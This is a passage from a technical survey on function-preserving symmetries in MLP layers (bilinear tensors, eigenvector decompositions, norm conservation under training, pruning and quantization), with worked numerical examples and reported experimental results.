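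Output k is then xᵀS_k x. Stacking the matrices S_k gives a third-order tensor with one index for the output and two for the input. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) uses the bilinear layer as its example of a layer that such a tensor describes exactly.

The tensor determines the function, and we can also read the tensor off the function. If e_j is the input with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere, then

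- (S_k)_jj = f_k(e_j)
- (S_k)_jl = (f_k(e_j + e_l) − f_k(e_j) − f_k(e_l))/2

Two bilinear layers therefore compute the same function exactly when their symmetrized tensors are equal. Without symmetrizing, equal tensors still imply equal functions, but layers that compute the same function can have different tensors. For example, *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) gives a unit's matrix as w_k v_kᵀ, which computes the right output but changes when we swap w_k and v_k, even though the function stays the same. A constant extra input accounts for biases, as in quadratic layers.

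### Two weight settings with one tensor

Take two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs.

| Setting | Unit | w_i | v_i | o_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| First | 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Second | 1 | (1, 2) | (1, −1/2) | (1, 0) |
| Second | 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−3/2, 1) |

The first setting computes x_1² − x_2² and x_1x_2. In the second, unit 1 computes x_1² + (3/2)x_1x_2 − x_2², and unit 2 cancels the middle term in the first output. At x = (2, 1), both settings output (3, 2). Both have the slices

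S_1 = [1, 0; 0, −1] and S_2 = [0, 1/2; 1/2, 0]

where a semicolon separates rows. No permutation, rescaling or swap relates the two settings, because (1, 2) is not parallel to any row of the first. The outgoing columns are not parallel in either setting, so the antisymmetric parts are what allow this equivalence.

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, compare networks by the cosine similarity of their symmetrized tensors. For a single layer, the score is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other, so these two settings score 1. The cosine similarity of their weight lists is 0.85, and negating both rows of unit 1 in the first setting lowers it to −0.05 without changing the function.

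They tested the measure on image classifiers with one bilinear layer, using photographs of house numbers. They trained the model to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9, which succeeded 96% of the time. They then computed how much more similar two checkpoints were when both came before or both came after this change than when the change fell between them. The difference was 0.24 for the tensors and 0.43 for the digit 9 slice, compared with 0.15 for the weight lists and 0.09 for outputs on clean images. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but this requires knowing about the diamond.

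Scores below 1 depend on which inner product we use. For x_1² + x_2² and x_1², the plain inner product of the tensors gives 0.71. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prefer an inner product that equals the average product of the two functions' outputs on standard normal inputs, which gives 0.82.

### Recovering a unit from its slice

If only one unit contributes to an output, we can recover its rows. A slice of the form (wvᵀ + vwᵀ)/2 has rank two unless w and v are parallel. Its nonzero eigenvalues are then

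(w·v + ‖w‖‖v‖)/2 and (w·v − ‖w‖‖v‖)/2

One is positive and the other is negative. Call them α and −β, with unit-length eigenvectors p and q. Then

α(p·x)² − β(q·x)² = (√α p·x + √β q·x)(√α p·x − √β q·x)

so w and v are √α p + √β q and √α p − √β q, up to scale and swap.

For unit 1 of the second setting, the slice is [1, 3/4; 3/4, −1]. Its eigenvalues are 1.25 and −1.25, with eigenvectors along (3, 1) and (1, −3). The sum and difference of these two vectors are (4, −2) and (2, 4), which are parallel to (1, −1/2) and (1, 2).

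A single unit cannot produce a rank-two slice whose two nonzero eigenvalues have the same sign, such as x_1² + x_2². In general, a slice with *a* positive and *b* negative eigenvalues needs max(*a*, *b*) units, because each unit supplies at most one eigenvalue of each sign.

### When the tensor determines the units

With two inputs, unusually many different sets of units can give the same tensor, because every quadratic function of two variables with eigenvalues of opposite signs is a product of two linear functions. Such products are rare when there are more inputs, and the tensor can then determine the units.

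Suppose the 2h rows w_i and v_i are linearly independent, which requires at least twice as many inputs as units. We ignore input directions to which no unit responds. Suppose also that the units are scaled so that their coefficients are 1 in the first output and c_i in the second, and that the c_i are all different. Then each c_i is a double eigenvalue of S_1⁻¹S_2, and its eigenvectors fill a plane on which every other unit is zero. On that plane, the first output is (w_i·x)(v_i·x), which we can factor. Any other layer with h units and the same outputs gives the same planes, so its units are the same up to order, scale and swapping w_i with v_i.

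This proof doesn't apply to transformer layers, which have more hidden units than inputs, but we can adapt the earlier argument for quadratic layers of width 4d. The adapted argument covers layers with d inputs, d outputs and up to 3d hidden units, where d is even and at least 24. We assign six units with nonparallel outgoing columns to each pair of outputs. On inputs where a group's twelve pre-activations are all zero, the products from the other units are linearly independent, because there are at most 3d − 6 of them and the space of quadratic functions on those inputs has dimension (d − 12)(d − 11)/2. Small weight changes that preserve the function therefore can't connect units outside the group to that group's outputs. Within a group, the twelve rows are linearly independent, so only the two scales of each unit are free to change.

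So generic weights of such a layer have only finitely many equivalents, apart from rescaling. This includes gated layers with 768 inputs and 2,048 hidden units, which have as many weights as Shazeer's 3,072-unit MLP.

### Eigenvectors for an output direction

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the tensor to look for input patterns that drive a chosen output. Their method has three steps:

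- Choose an output direction r, such as the direction that raises the score of one class.
- Combine the slices into one symmetric matrix, Q = Σ r_k S_k.
- Find its orthonormal eigenvectors q_i and eigenvalues λ_i.

The output along r is then exactly Σ λ_i (q_i·x)². Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues contribute most, and the sum has no cross terms between eigenvectors. Because each q_i·x is squared, x and −x activate an eigenvector equally, and the sign of q_i is arbitrary.

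They applied this to classifiers with a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear output. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the top eigenvectors looked like strokes or whole digits. On Fashion-MNIST's clothing images, they looked like edge detectors, such as one for the gap between trouser legs. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. The top eigenvectors of separately trained MNIST models of the same size had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. In an earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) found that keeping ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1% in a model of width 300.

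The pictures depend on how the model was trained. Without regularization, the eigenvectors picked out individual pixels near the edge of the image. Adding noise to the training images made them more digit-like, which the 2024 papers describe as removing signs of overfitting. Pearce and colleagues also write that noise lowers the rank of the spectrum, but in the measurements in their appendix, noise increased the number of important eigenvectors and weight decay reduced it.

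They also tried a task with a known answer, in which the model had to decide whether an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. The decomposition found one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the target picture. This is an easy case for the method, since a single squared function responds to both a pattern and its negative. The model needed biases to learn the threshold.

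### Results on language models

In a language model, the output directions must come from another source, and Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders. These learn a large dictionary of directions, called features, and express each activation vector as a sum of a few of them.

In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, one output feature was active on words such as "not" and raised the probability of positive words. Its matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Their eigenvectors alone predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. The strongest interactions were between negation features and features for negative words, and neither kind had much effect alone.

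We can factor these two terms, as we did for a single unit, into the product of two linear functions. The directions of these functions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of (0.62 − 0.66)/(0.62 + 0.66) ≈ −0.03. An input along only one of the directions contributes almost nothing, which fits the reported behaviour. The factors therefore seem easier to interpret than the eigenvectors, each of which combines both directions. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example.

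They also tested more features, both in this model and in two larger ones with 162 and 335 million parameters. On inputs where a feature was active, using one eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and using two gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features.

These figures depend heavily on the autoencoder. On the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the mean correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 but lowered its normalized reconstruction error only from 0.17 to 0.15. The bilinear layer's weights did not change, so a low correlation may reflect a poorly chosen output direction rather than a complicated layer.

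### What the eigenvectors depend on

Eigenvectors also depend on the inner product, because they have to be orthogonal. For x_1x_2 in the usual coordinates, the decomposition is

x_1x_2 = ¼(x_1 + x_2)² − ¼(x_1 − x_2)²

If we measure x_1 in units twice as large, the same procedure gives

x_1x_2 = ½(x_1/2 + x_2)² − ½(x_1/2 − x_2)²

The squared linear functions differ, although the function is the same. Only the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues stay the same under every invertible change of coordinates. The factors x_1 and x_2 do not depend on the coordinates, apart from scale.

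Such changes occur in real models. In a transformer, moving the gains of the normalization before the MLP into the MLP's weights preserves the function but generally changes the eigenvectors. In the image classifiers, Pearce and colleagues computed eigenvectors after the embedding and projected them back to pixels. If we multiply the embedding by an invertible matrix R and the layer's rows by R⁻¹, the classifier computes the same function, but the projected eigenvectors can change unless R is orthogonal.

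The input data can provide an inner product. If C is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the eigenvalues of CQ stay the same under every invertible linear change of input coordinates, because such a change turns CQ into R⁻¹CQR. If the eigenvalues are distinct, the corresponding squared functions also stay the same. The result is then well defined, but it depends on the input data as well as the weights.

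The eigenvectors also depend on the output direction. In the two-unit example, those for the first output lie along the coordinate axes, and those for the second lie along the diagonals. For combinations of the outputs, they can lie anywhere in between. Pearce and colleagues describe an alternative that doesn't require choosing a direction, which is to flatten the tensor into a matrix and use its singular value decomposition to find the most important output directions. This requires an inner product on the outputs as well as the inputs.

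The eigenvectors also don't correspond to hidden units. Even for a single unit, they bisect the angles between the lines along w and v. This isn't a problem for describing one readout, which doesn't determine the units anyway. But the whole layer often does determine them, and an eigenvector may combine many units that other outputs use separately.

Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that orthogonality may also make eigenvectors harder to interpret when many eigenvalues are large. *Weight-based Decomposition* notes that, because of the square, one eigenvector can represent two different patterns with opposite signs, as happened with 1s of different slants.

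### Deeper bilinear models

We can apply the method to a stack of bilinear layers by treating each eigenvector of the last layer as an output direction for the layer before it. *Weight-based Decomposition* did this for two layers. The number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth. At width 300, two layers give up to 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per digit, and three layers give up to 27 million.

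Stacking layers also adds a symmetry. If there is no activation or residual connection between two layers, we can multiply the first layer's output by any invertible matrix R and the next layer's incoming rows by R⁻¹ without changing the network's function. The function therefore doesn't uniquely determine an inner layer's tensor or its singular values.

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, use this freedom to simplify a network. They make each layer's tensor orthonormal, moving the remainder into the next layer, and then find which directions between layers matter most for the final output. In a three-layer classifier of house numbers, they removed about 70% of the directions between layers without losing accuracy. The effective number of dimensions at the four interfaces was 2 to 13, whereas analysing each layer separately gave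 83 to 229.

The tensor of a whole deep network quickly becomes too large to store. Three layers compute a polynomial of degree 8, so with 256 inputs and a constant the full tensor has about 2 × 10¹⁹ entries per output. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute their similarity score one layer at a time instead. This requires symmetrizing each layer separately, which misses some equivalences.

In the earlier example from Usevich and colleagues, two networks with two quadratic layers each compute the same second output, one as (x² − y²)² and the other as (x² + y²)² − (2xy)². But when each layer is symmetrized separately, the plain inner product of the two tensors for that output is zero. A low score therefore doesn't prove that two deep networks compute different functions.

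### The cost compared with SwiGLU

The bilinear layer came close to SwiGLU in Shazeer's test, and later comparisons mostly agree for language models. The first two rows of the table come from a six-layer model that Pearce and colleagues trained on children's stories. The other rows come from *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025). All figures are losses, so lower is better.

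| Test | Bilinear | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.321 |
| Stories, same training time | 1.337 | 1.336 |
| Stories, smaller model | 1.907 | 1.904 |
| MNIST | 0.143 | 0.073 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.567 | 0.361 |

The larger gaps on images come partly from differences in confidence rather than in error rate. Both layers reached 97.8% accuracy on MNIST, but the bilinear layer was about two percentage points behind on Fashion-MNIST. Dooms and colleagues report equal accuracy for their deep bilinear networks in their abstract, but in their results these networks score 1.5 to 2.2 points below ReLU networks at every depth tested.

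In the largest comparison, *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained four language models with about 500 million parameters. Bilinear and SwiGLU layers needed about the same amount of training to reach a given loss. Riggs also replaced the attention layers with polynomial ones and estimates that the resulting model needed about 4% more data. In smaller models, the polynomial variants did much worse, which Riggs attributes to training settings tuned for standard models of that size.

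Abohwo and Mosen tried to close the gap by adding to the gate an activation that is roughly linear for small inputs and levels off for large ones. This activation gave the lowest loss on stories, 1.902, and the most important eigenvectors of the resulting layers had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of bilinear layers. But the tensor no longer determines the function, because swapping a unit's two rows leaves the tensor unchanged but generally changes the output.

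We can also convert an existing model to use bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues started from TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters. Its gate uses the activation z·s(βz), where s is the logistic function and β = 1. They gradually lowered β to 0, which leaves the linear function z/2. After 400 million tokens of training, the model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept SwiGLU and received the same training. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) instead approximates ordinary MLPs with polynomials, leaving the model unchanged. The tensor's eigenvectors then describe the original MLP only as well as the approximation fits it.

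## How training chooses among equivalent weights

Two networks that compute the same function may stop doing so after a single training step. Rescaling a hidden unit causes this divergence, but reordering hidden units does not, because common optimizers such as gradient descent and Adam treat all positions alike.

Take a unit with one up weight u and one outgoing weight o, and let the loss be ½(uo)², which depends only on their product. The settings (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (20, 0.05) all have product 1. The gradients are uo² on u and u²o on o, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate 0.01 has these effects:

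- From (1, 1), the product falls to 0.98.
- From (10, 0.1), it falls to 0, the minimum of the loss.
- From (20, 0.05), it overshoots to about −3, which raises the loss from 0.5 to 4.5.

As in the earlier ReLU example, rescaling multiplies the gradients of the two weights by reciprocal factors. The smaller weight gets the larger gradient, so a strong imbalance acts much like a higher learning rate.

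### Conserved norm differences

Let u be the up row of a SwiGLU unit and o its outgoing column. The loss L is the same at (cu, o/c) for every nonzero c, so its derivative with respect to c is zero. At c = 1 this gives

u·∇_u L = o·∇_o L

Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, u moves at rate −∇_u L and o at rate −∇_o L. So ‖u‖² changes at rate −2u·∇_u L, and ‖o‖² at rate −2o·∇_o L. These rates are equal, so ‖u‖² − ‖o‖² stays constant throughout training.

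In the example, this difference is 0 at (1, 1) and 99.99 at (10, 0.1), so gradient flow from these two points cannot reach the same weights. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* credits Du, Hu and Lee (2018) with proving the conservation law for layer norms in networks with activations like ReLU.

The same derivation works for every continuous rescaling in the earlier sections:

| Hidden unit | Conserved by gradient flow |
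|---|---|
| ReLU | ‖w‖² + b² − ‖o‖² |
| Squared ReLU | ‖w‖² + b² − 2‖o‖² |
| SwiGLU, GEGLU | ‖u‖² − ‖o‖² |
| ReGLU | ‖g‖² − ‖o‖² and ‖u‖² − ‖o‖² |
| Bilinear | ‖w‖² − ‖o‖² and ‖v‖² − ‖o‖² |
| GELU, SiLU | Nothing of this kind |

Squared ReLU has a factor of 2 because multiplying w by c requires dividing o by c².

The derivation does not apply to GELU, because only permutations preserve the function for all weights, and they do not form a continuous family. We can still compute how the ReLU quantity, ‖w‖² + b² − ‖o‖², changes for a GELU unit. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the MLP's output, and φ the standard normal density. The quantity then changes at a rate of −2 times the average of (o·δ)z²φ(z) over the training inputs. The factor z²φ(z) peaks at 0.29 when abs(z) = √2 and falls to 0.002 when abs(z) = 4, so the quantity stays nearly constant if the unit's pre-activations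 are mostly large in absolute value.

### The effect of an L2 penalty

Suppose we add the penalty (λ/2)(‖u‖² + ‖o‖²) to the loss. Under gradient flow, the difference Δ = ‖u‖² − ‖o‖² then satisfies dΔ/dt = −2λΔ, so it decays as e^(−2λt).

The penalty alone shrinks both vectors by the same factor, so the ratio of their lengths stays the same. The ratio moves towards 1 because the gradient of the original loss changes both squared lengths by the same amount. For example, suppose the penalty halves squared lengths of 100 and 1 to 50 and 0.5, and the gradient of the original loss then adds 10 to each. They become 60 and 10.5, and their ratio falls from 100 to about 5.7.

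Minimizing the penalty over equivalent weights gives the same balance. The sum c²‖u‖² + ‖o‖²/c² is smallest when c² = ‖o‖/‖u‖. Both vectors then have length √(‖u‖‖o‖), and the sum is 2‖u‖‖o‖. Rescaling doesn't change this minimum, which is twice the Frobenius norm of the matrix o uᵀ, so the penalty on a balanced unit depends only on the size of a matrix that affects the function.

Rescaling other weights cannot compensate for a change in the scale of a SwiGLU gate row. An L2 penalty on the gate row therefore directly favours a gate that opens more gradually, and it has the same effect on the incoming row of a GELU unit.

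A bilinear unit has three vectors to balance. If we multiply w by α and v by β and divide o by αβ, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

α²‖w‖² + β²‖v‖² + ‖o‖²/(αβ)² ≥ 3(‖w‖‖v‖‖o‖)^(2/3)

with equality when all three rescaled vectors have the same length. For lengths 8, 1 and 1, balancing reduces the sum of squares from 66 to 12, with each length equal to 2. Under gradient flow with the penalty, both conserved differences from the table shrink by e^(−2λt).

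The exponent 2/3 also makes the penalty lower when the same contribution comes from fewer units. Splitting this unit into two identical ones that each contribute half raises the smallest possible sum from 12 to 15.1. Splitting a ReLU unit this way leaves its smallest possible sum unchanged.

### Finite steps, Adam and decoupled weight decay

Real training takes finite steps, so the difference is no longer exactly constant. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η and no penalty changes it by

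η²(‖∇_u L‖² − ‖∇_o L‖²)

In the example, the step from (10, 0.1) changes it by about −0.01.

Adam breaks the conservation law more strongly than gradient descent does. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the recent typical size of that gradient. On the first step from (10, 0.1), it moves both weights by 0.01, even though their gradients differ by a factor of 100. This changes the difference between their squares by −0.198, about 20 times as much as gradient descent does. The identity u·∇_u L = o·∇_o L still holds, but Adam does not move the weights along the gradient.

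AdamW, the version of Adam usually used for language models, also applies decoupled weight decay, which multiplies each weight by a number slightly below 1 at every step instead of adding a penalty to the loss. This shrinks Δ but preserves the ratio of the lengths. With gradient descent, the data gradient would then bring the lengths closer together. But Adam's steps need not change both squared lengths equally, so the proof that the lengths become balanced does not apply to AdamW.

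*Same Function, Different Trajectory* derives the AdamW settings that keep two equivalent networks equivalent during training. If a weight in one network is s times as large as in the other, its learning rate must also be s times as large, and its weight decay and the small constant that AdamW adds to the denominator must be divided by s. Using the same learning rate for both networks violates this condition.

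The paper proves a similar result for gradient descent, momentum methods and Lion, an optimizer that uses only the signs of its updates. Making a matrix c times larger makes its gradients c times smaller, but it then needs updates c times larger. None of these optimizers makes larger updates when gradients are smaller. An optimizer could do this by using both matrices' gradients, for example by multiplying each gradient by the squared norm of the other.

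### Training after a deliberate rescaling

The same paper measured the effect in language models by multiplying the up matrix of layer ℓ by e^(0.2ℓ), counting layers from zero, and dividing the outgoing matrix by the same factor. Some experiments also rescaled pairs of attention matrices. All models in the table used SwiGLU and were trained with AdamW on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last three columns give perplexity, the exponential of the prediction loss, so lower is better.

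| Parameters | Layers | Rescaled pairs | Seeds | Original | Rescaled | Rescaled, then rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.5 million | 12 | MLP | 1 | 31.79 | 32.48 | 31.77 |
| 63.3 million | 48 | MLP | 1 | 28.48 | 63.24 | 28.46 |
| 31 million | 12 | MLP, attention | 7 | 20.83 | 21.58 | 20.80 |
| 123.8 million | 24 | MLP, attention | 3 | 19.86 | 41.12 | 19.96 |
| 296.7 million | 32 | MLP, attention | 3 | 25.51 | 111.45 | 25.64 |
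| 1.2 billion | 22 | MLP, attention | 1 | 23.81 | 221.24 | 23.70 |

The last column uses the paper's method, SAGGS. Every 100 steps, it multiplies one matrix of each pair by a factor and divides the other by the same factor, which makes their norms equal or brings them closer together. The runs in the first two rows also use a penalty on imbalance. A SwiGLU layer has one free scale per hidden unit, but SAGGS uses only one factor per pair of matrices, so individual units can remain unbalanced.

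Only the first two rows isolate the SwiGLU rescaling, and each has a single seed. The rescaling factors are also extreme, reaching 9 in the last layer of the 12-layer models and about 12,000 in the 48-layer one. When the weights had not been deliberately rescaled, rebalancing changed perplexity by less than 0.1 in every SwiGLU model where the paper tested it. Imbalance also does not always hurt, since rescaling alone improved perplexity from 34.39 to 34.20 in a 22-million-parameter ReLU model with three seeds.

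AdamW removed part of the imbalance on its own. In the 25.5-million-parameter model, rescaling made the norm of the last up matrix about 81 times that of its partner. By the end of training, the largest ratio in any layer was about 2. In the 48-layer model, the largest ratio fell from about 150 million to about 6,000. The ratios probably fell because weight decay shrinks the enlarged matrix and Adam's steps are large relative to the shrunken one.

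Rescaling can also harm a model partway through training. The paper reports an experiment with seven seeds in which the 123.8-million-parameter model trained for 10,000 steps, had its MLP and attention pairs rescaled and its optimizer reset, and then trained for another 5,000 steps. The rescaling and any initial rebalancing changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001, but the final perplexity was 24.62 with rescaling alone, 20.85 with rescaling and rebalancing, and 20.84 with no rescaling. Checking the loss immediately after such an edit would therefore not reveal the problem.

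### Gradient size as a measure of importance

Some pruning methods remove the parts of a network with the smallest gradients. Rescaling can change which parts those are, even before any further training. For a SwiGLU unit whose gradients on u and o have norms p and q, rescaling by c changes their combined squared size to

p²/c² + c²q²

If p and q are nonzero, this has no upper limit as c varies. *Same Function, Different Gradients* proves that, by choosing a scale for each unit, we can put the units in any order by gradient size without changing the function.

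Less extreme rescalings also changed the rankings in trained models. For SwiGLU units in TinyLlama, the median overlap between the highest-ranked units before and after rescaling was 0.352. In 66 tests on attention heads in text classifiers, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after rescaling was one third. In one classifier, the two rankings differed on 4 of the 22 heads to remove. Accuracy after pruning was 50.92% with one ranking and 94.84% with the other, although the models had made identical predictions before pruning.

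Multiplying each gradient norm by the norm of the corresponding weights cancels the scale, and the top three heads then agreed in all 66 tests. However, the paper notes that pruning with balanced weights can still reduce accuracy, even though it gives the same result for every equivalent network.

### Optimizers that respect rescaling

SAGGS corrects the weights between ordinary optimizer steps. Shirodkar instead changes the steps themselves in the Dead-Direction Conditioner (DDC). For a rescalable pair of matrices, the method works as follows:

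- It writes each matrix as a norm times a direction.
- It takes the logarithms of the two norms. Rescaling by c adds log c to one and subtracts it from the other, leaving both directions unchanged.
- It applies Adam to the directions, and separately to the sum and difference of the log norms.

In these coordinates, equivalent networks have the same gradients, so they receive the same updates and remain equivalent. One variant never updates the difference of the log norms, so the ratio of the norms stays fixed. Gradient flow instead keeps the difference of the squared norms fixed.

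Shirodkar reports that, for a language model trained well past the point of fitting its data, the gap between validation and training loss was 0.67 with DDC and 5.88 with AdamW. A smaller gap can partly reflect a worse fit to the training data, but an image classifier also reached a lower validation loss with DDC, 1.71 instead of 2.12. DDC also respects several other symmetries, including rotations within attention heads, so these comparisons do not show how much of the gain comes from MLP rescaling.

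The rescaling part of DDC does not work with Muon, an optimizer that replaces each matrix update with a nearly orthogonal matrix. This replacement removes the scales that DDC adjusts, so Shirodkar uses Adam for the rescalable pairs.

### Norm balance in trained and released models

The SwiGLU models that *Same Function, Different Trajectory* trained without rescaling stayed close to balance. In the 25.5-million, 63.3-million and 1.2-billion-parameter models, the norms of the up and outgoing matrices differed by at most about 6% in any layer at the end of training. The norms had started nearly equal because both matrices drew their initial weights from the same distribution. Some training recipes divide the initial outgoing matrix by √(2L) in a model with L layers, which would make the up matrix's initial norm about 7 times the outgoing matrix's in a 24-layer model.

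The paper also surveys eleven released checkpoints, including SwiGLU models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1 families, but it shows their MLP balance only as a colour map and gives numbers only for attention. In Pythia 410M, the query and key matrices started with almost equal norms but differed by a factor of up to 6 in deep layers after training. In Pythia 1B, they stayed within about 4% of each other. For eight released text and image classifiers, *Same Function, Different Gradients* reports balancing factors between 0.837 and 1.077, which correspond to norm ratios between about 0.70 and 1.16.

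These figures compare whole matrices. A layer's matrices can have equal norms even when some of its units have long up rows and short outgoing columns and others have the reverse.

### Quantization and compression

Quantization stores weights using a small set of evenly spaced values. If a whole matrix shares one spacing, its largest entry usually determines that spacing, and much smaller entries round to zero. Rescaling units beforehand can prevent this.

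Suppose two units have up rows (7, −3) and (0.2, 0.1), with outgoing weights 1 and 20. We choose one spacing for each matrix and round its entries to whole-number multiples of that spacing, from −7 to 7. The second up row and the first outgoing weight both round to zero, so neither unit contributes anything.

We now rescale each unit until its outgoing weight is as large as the largest entry of its up row. The up rows become about (2.65, −1.13) and (2, 1), with outgoing weights 2.65 and 2. After quantization, the first unit's contribution is exact. The second unit's up row times its outgoing weight is about (3.6, 2.1), close to the true value of (4, 2).

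According to *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Nagel and colleagues (2019) equalize weight ranges across adjacent layers in this way. In SwiGLU, this works for the up and outgoing matrices but not for the gate. According to the same paper, the chosen scales can also affect which parts later gradient-based pruning removes.

Free scales can also help shrink a model's file without rounding its weights further, but the gain in Koike-Akino's search was less than 0.01% of the compressed size.

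## Which measurements on MLP weights are well defined

If a measurement on weights describes what a network computes, it should give the same result for all weights that compute the same function. We can test this by applying a random function-preserving change to the weights, checking that the outputs stay the same, and repeating the measurement. *Same Function, Different Gradients* uses this procedure for gradient-based scores, and counts a test as valid only if the outputs agree up to rounding error. In one test on GPT-2-large, rounding alone changed the most likely next token in 0.0492% of cases.

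If even one function-preserving weight change alters a measurement, the function does not determine that measurement. A measurement that stays the same has only been shown to be invariant to the kinds of change we tried. For example, if we rescaled SwiGLU units only by positive factors, we would miss the cosines that change sign under negative factors.

### Common measurements in four kinds of layer

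The table shows how the weight changes in each layer's group affect common measurements on one hidden unit. "Sign varies" means that the sign can change but the absolute value stays fixed. If a permutation moves the unit, we follow it to its new position, except in the row for the index.

| Measurement | ReLU | GELU | SwiGLU | Bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of an incoming row | Varies | Fixed | Gate fixed, up varies | Varies |
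| Length of the outgoing column | Varies | Fixed | Varies | Varies |
| Product of the lengths of all the unit's vectors | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Cosine of an incoming row with the outgoing column | Fixed | Fixed | Up fixed, gate's sign varies | Sign varies |
| Cosine between the two incoming rows | – | – | Sign varies | Sign varies |
| Sign of the activation | Fixed | Fixed | Varies | Varies |
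| Size of the activation | Varies | Fixed | Varies | Varies |
| Index of the unit | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| Contribution to the output | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

In SwiGLU, the product of the up row's length and the outgoing column's length is also fixed. In a bilinear layer, no product of only two lengths is fixed, and a unit's two input rows can be swapped without changing the function, which exchanges their cosines with the outgoing column. The interaction tensor does not have these ambiguities, but it describes the whole layer rather than one unit.

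A unit's index identifies it only within one stored set of weights. Sweeney shows the same problem for residual-stream coordinates. He renumbered a model's coordinates and reordered its steering vectors (vectors added to activations to change behaviour) to match. The steering effects changed by less than 0.0001, but the ten highest-ranked coordinate numbers included none of the original ten. His test for claims about numbered coordinates also requires the results to agree after mapping the new numbers back to the old ones.

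Even the "fixed" entries can vary for special weights. In the earlier three-unit GELU example, flipping all three units preserves the function but changes the first unit's contribution at x = (1, 2) from 0.84 to −0.16.

### A SwiGLU unit rescaled by −2

Take a SwiGLU unit with gate row g = (4, 3), up row u = (3, 4) and outgoing column o = (1, 0). We multiply u by −2 and divide o by −2.

| Quantity | Before | After |
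|---|---|---|
| u | (3, 4) | (−6, −8) |
| o | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0) |
| ‖u‖ | 5 | 10 |
| ‖u‖‖o‖ | 5 | 5 |
| cos(u, o) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| cos(g, u) | 0.96 | −0.96 |
| cos(g, o) | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Activation at x = (1, 0) | 11.78 | −23.57 |
| Contribution at x = (1, 0) | (11.78, 0) | (11.78, 0) |

If another unit has an up row of length 7, this unit ranks below it before the change and above it afterwards. Ranking SwiGLU units by the length of their gate rows avoids this problem, but it orders them by how sharply their gates open.

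Ranking units by ‖u‖‖o‖ is also well defined, but it can be a poor guide to importance because it doesn't account for how often the gate is open. The corresponding product for a ReLU unit, ‖w‖‖o‖, leaves out the bias. A unit with w = (1, 0), o = (1, 0) and b = −100 has the same product as one with b = 0, but it is off for every input whose first coordinate is below 100.

We can delete a unit and measure how much the loss changes, instead of using lengths. That change depends only on the unit's contribution, so rescaling cannot affect it. *Same Function, Different Gradients* ranked attention heads by deletion and found the same top three before and after rescaling in all 66 tests. A score that takes less compute is the unit's activation times the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. Rescaling multiplies one factor by ν and divides the other by ν, so the product stays the same.

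### Positive and negative activations of gated units

For one ReLU unit, rescaling multiplies all activations by the same positive number, so the order of inputs from weakest to strongest activation is well defined. In SwiGLU, the factor can be negative, which reverses the order. Which inputs activate a SwiGLU unit most strongly therefore depends on an arbitrary sign in the stored weights, so we need to look at both ends of the range to describe the unit.

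Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, take this sign freedom into account. They classify the gated units of 12 language models by the cosines between each unit's vectors. Because flipping both u and o preserves the function, they keep the sign of cos(u, o) but use the absolute value of cos(g, o). With a threshold of 0.5, this gives six classes:

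| cos(u, o) | Absolute cos(g, o) above 0.5 | Absolute cos(g, o) below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| In between | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

An enrichment unit detects a direction in the residual stream and adds more of it, while a depletion unit removes some of it. The conditional versions add or remove it only when the gate detects something else. The example unit is an enrichment unit before and after the change.

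In all 12 models, the median of cos(u, o) is positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of the units are outside the orthogonal class, and more than 80% of those are conditional enrichment units. These results don't depend on which sign the stored weights happen to have.

Gerstner and Schütze correctly write that the signs of cos(g, u) and cos(g, o) carry no information on their own. The sign of their product is well defined, however, because negating both u and o reverses both cosines, and taking absolute values discards this sign. On an input along g, the unit writes a positive multiple of (g·u)o, so it adds to the direction its gate detects if the product is positive and subtracts from it if the product is negative. For example, if u = (0, 1) and o = (1, 0), the unit reinforces its gate direction when g = (0.8, 0.6) and reduces it when g = (0.8,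 −0.6). Both are proportional change units in the classification.

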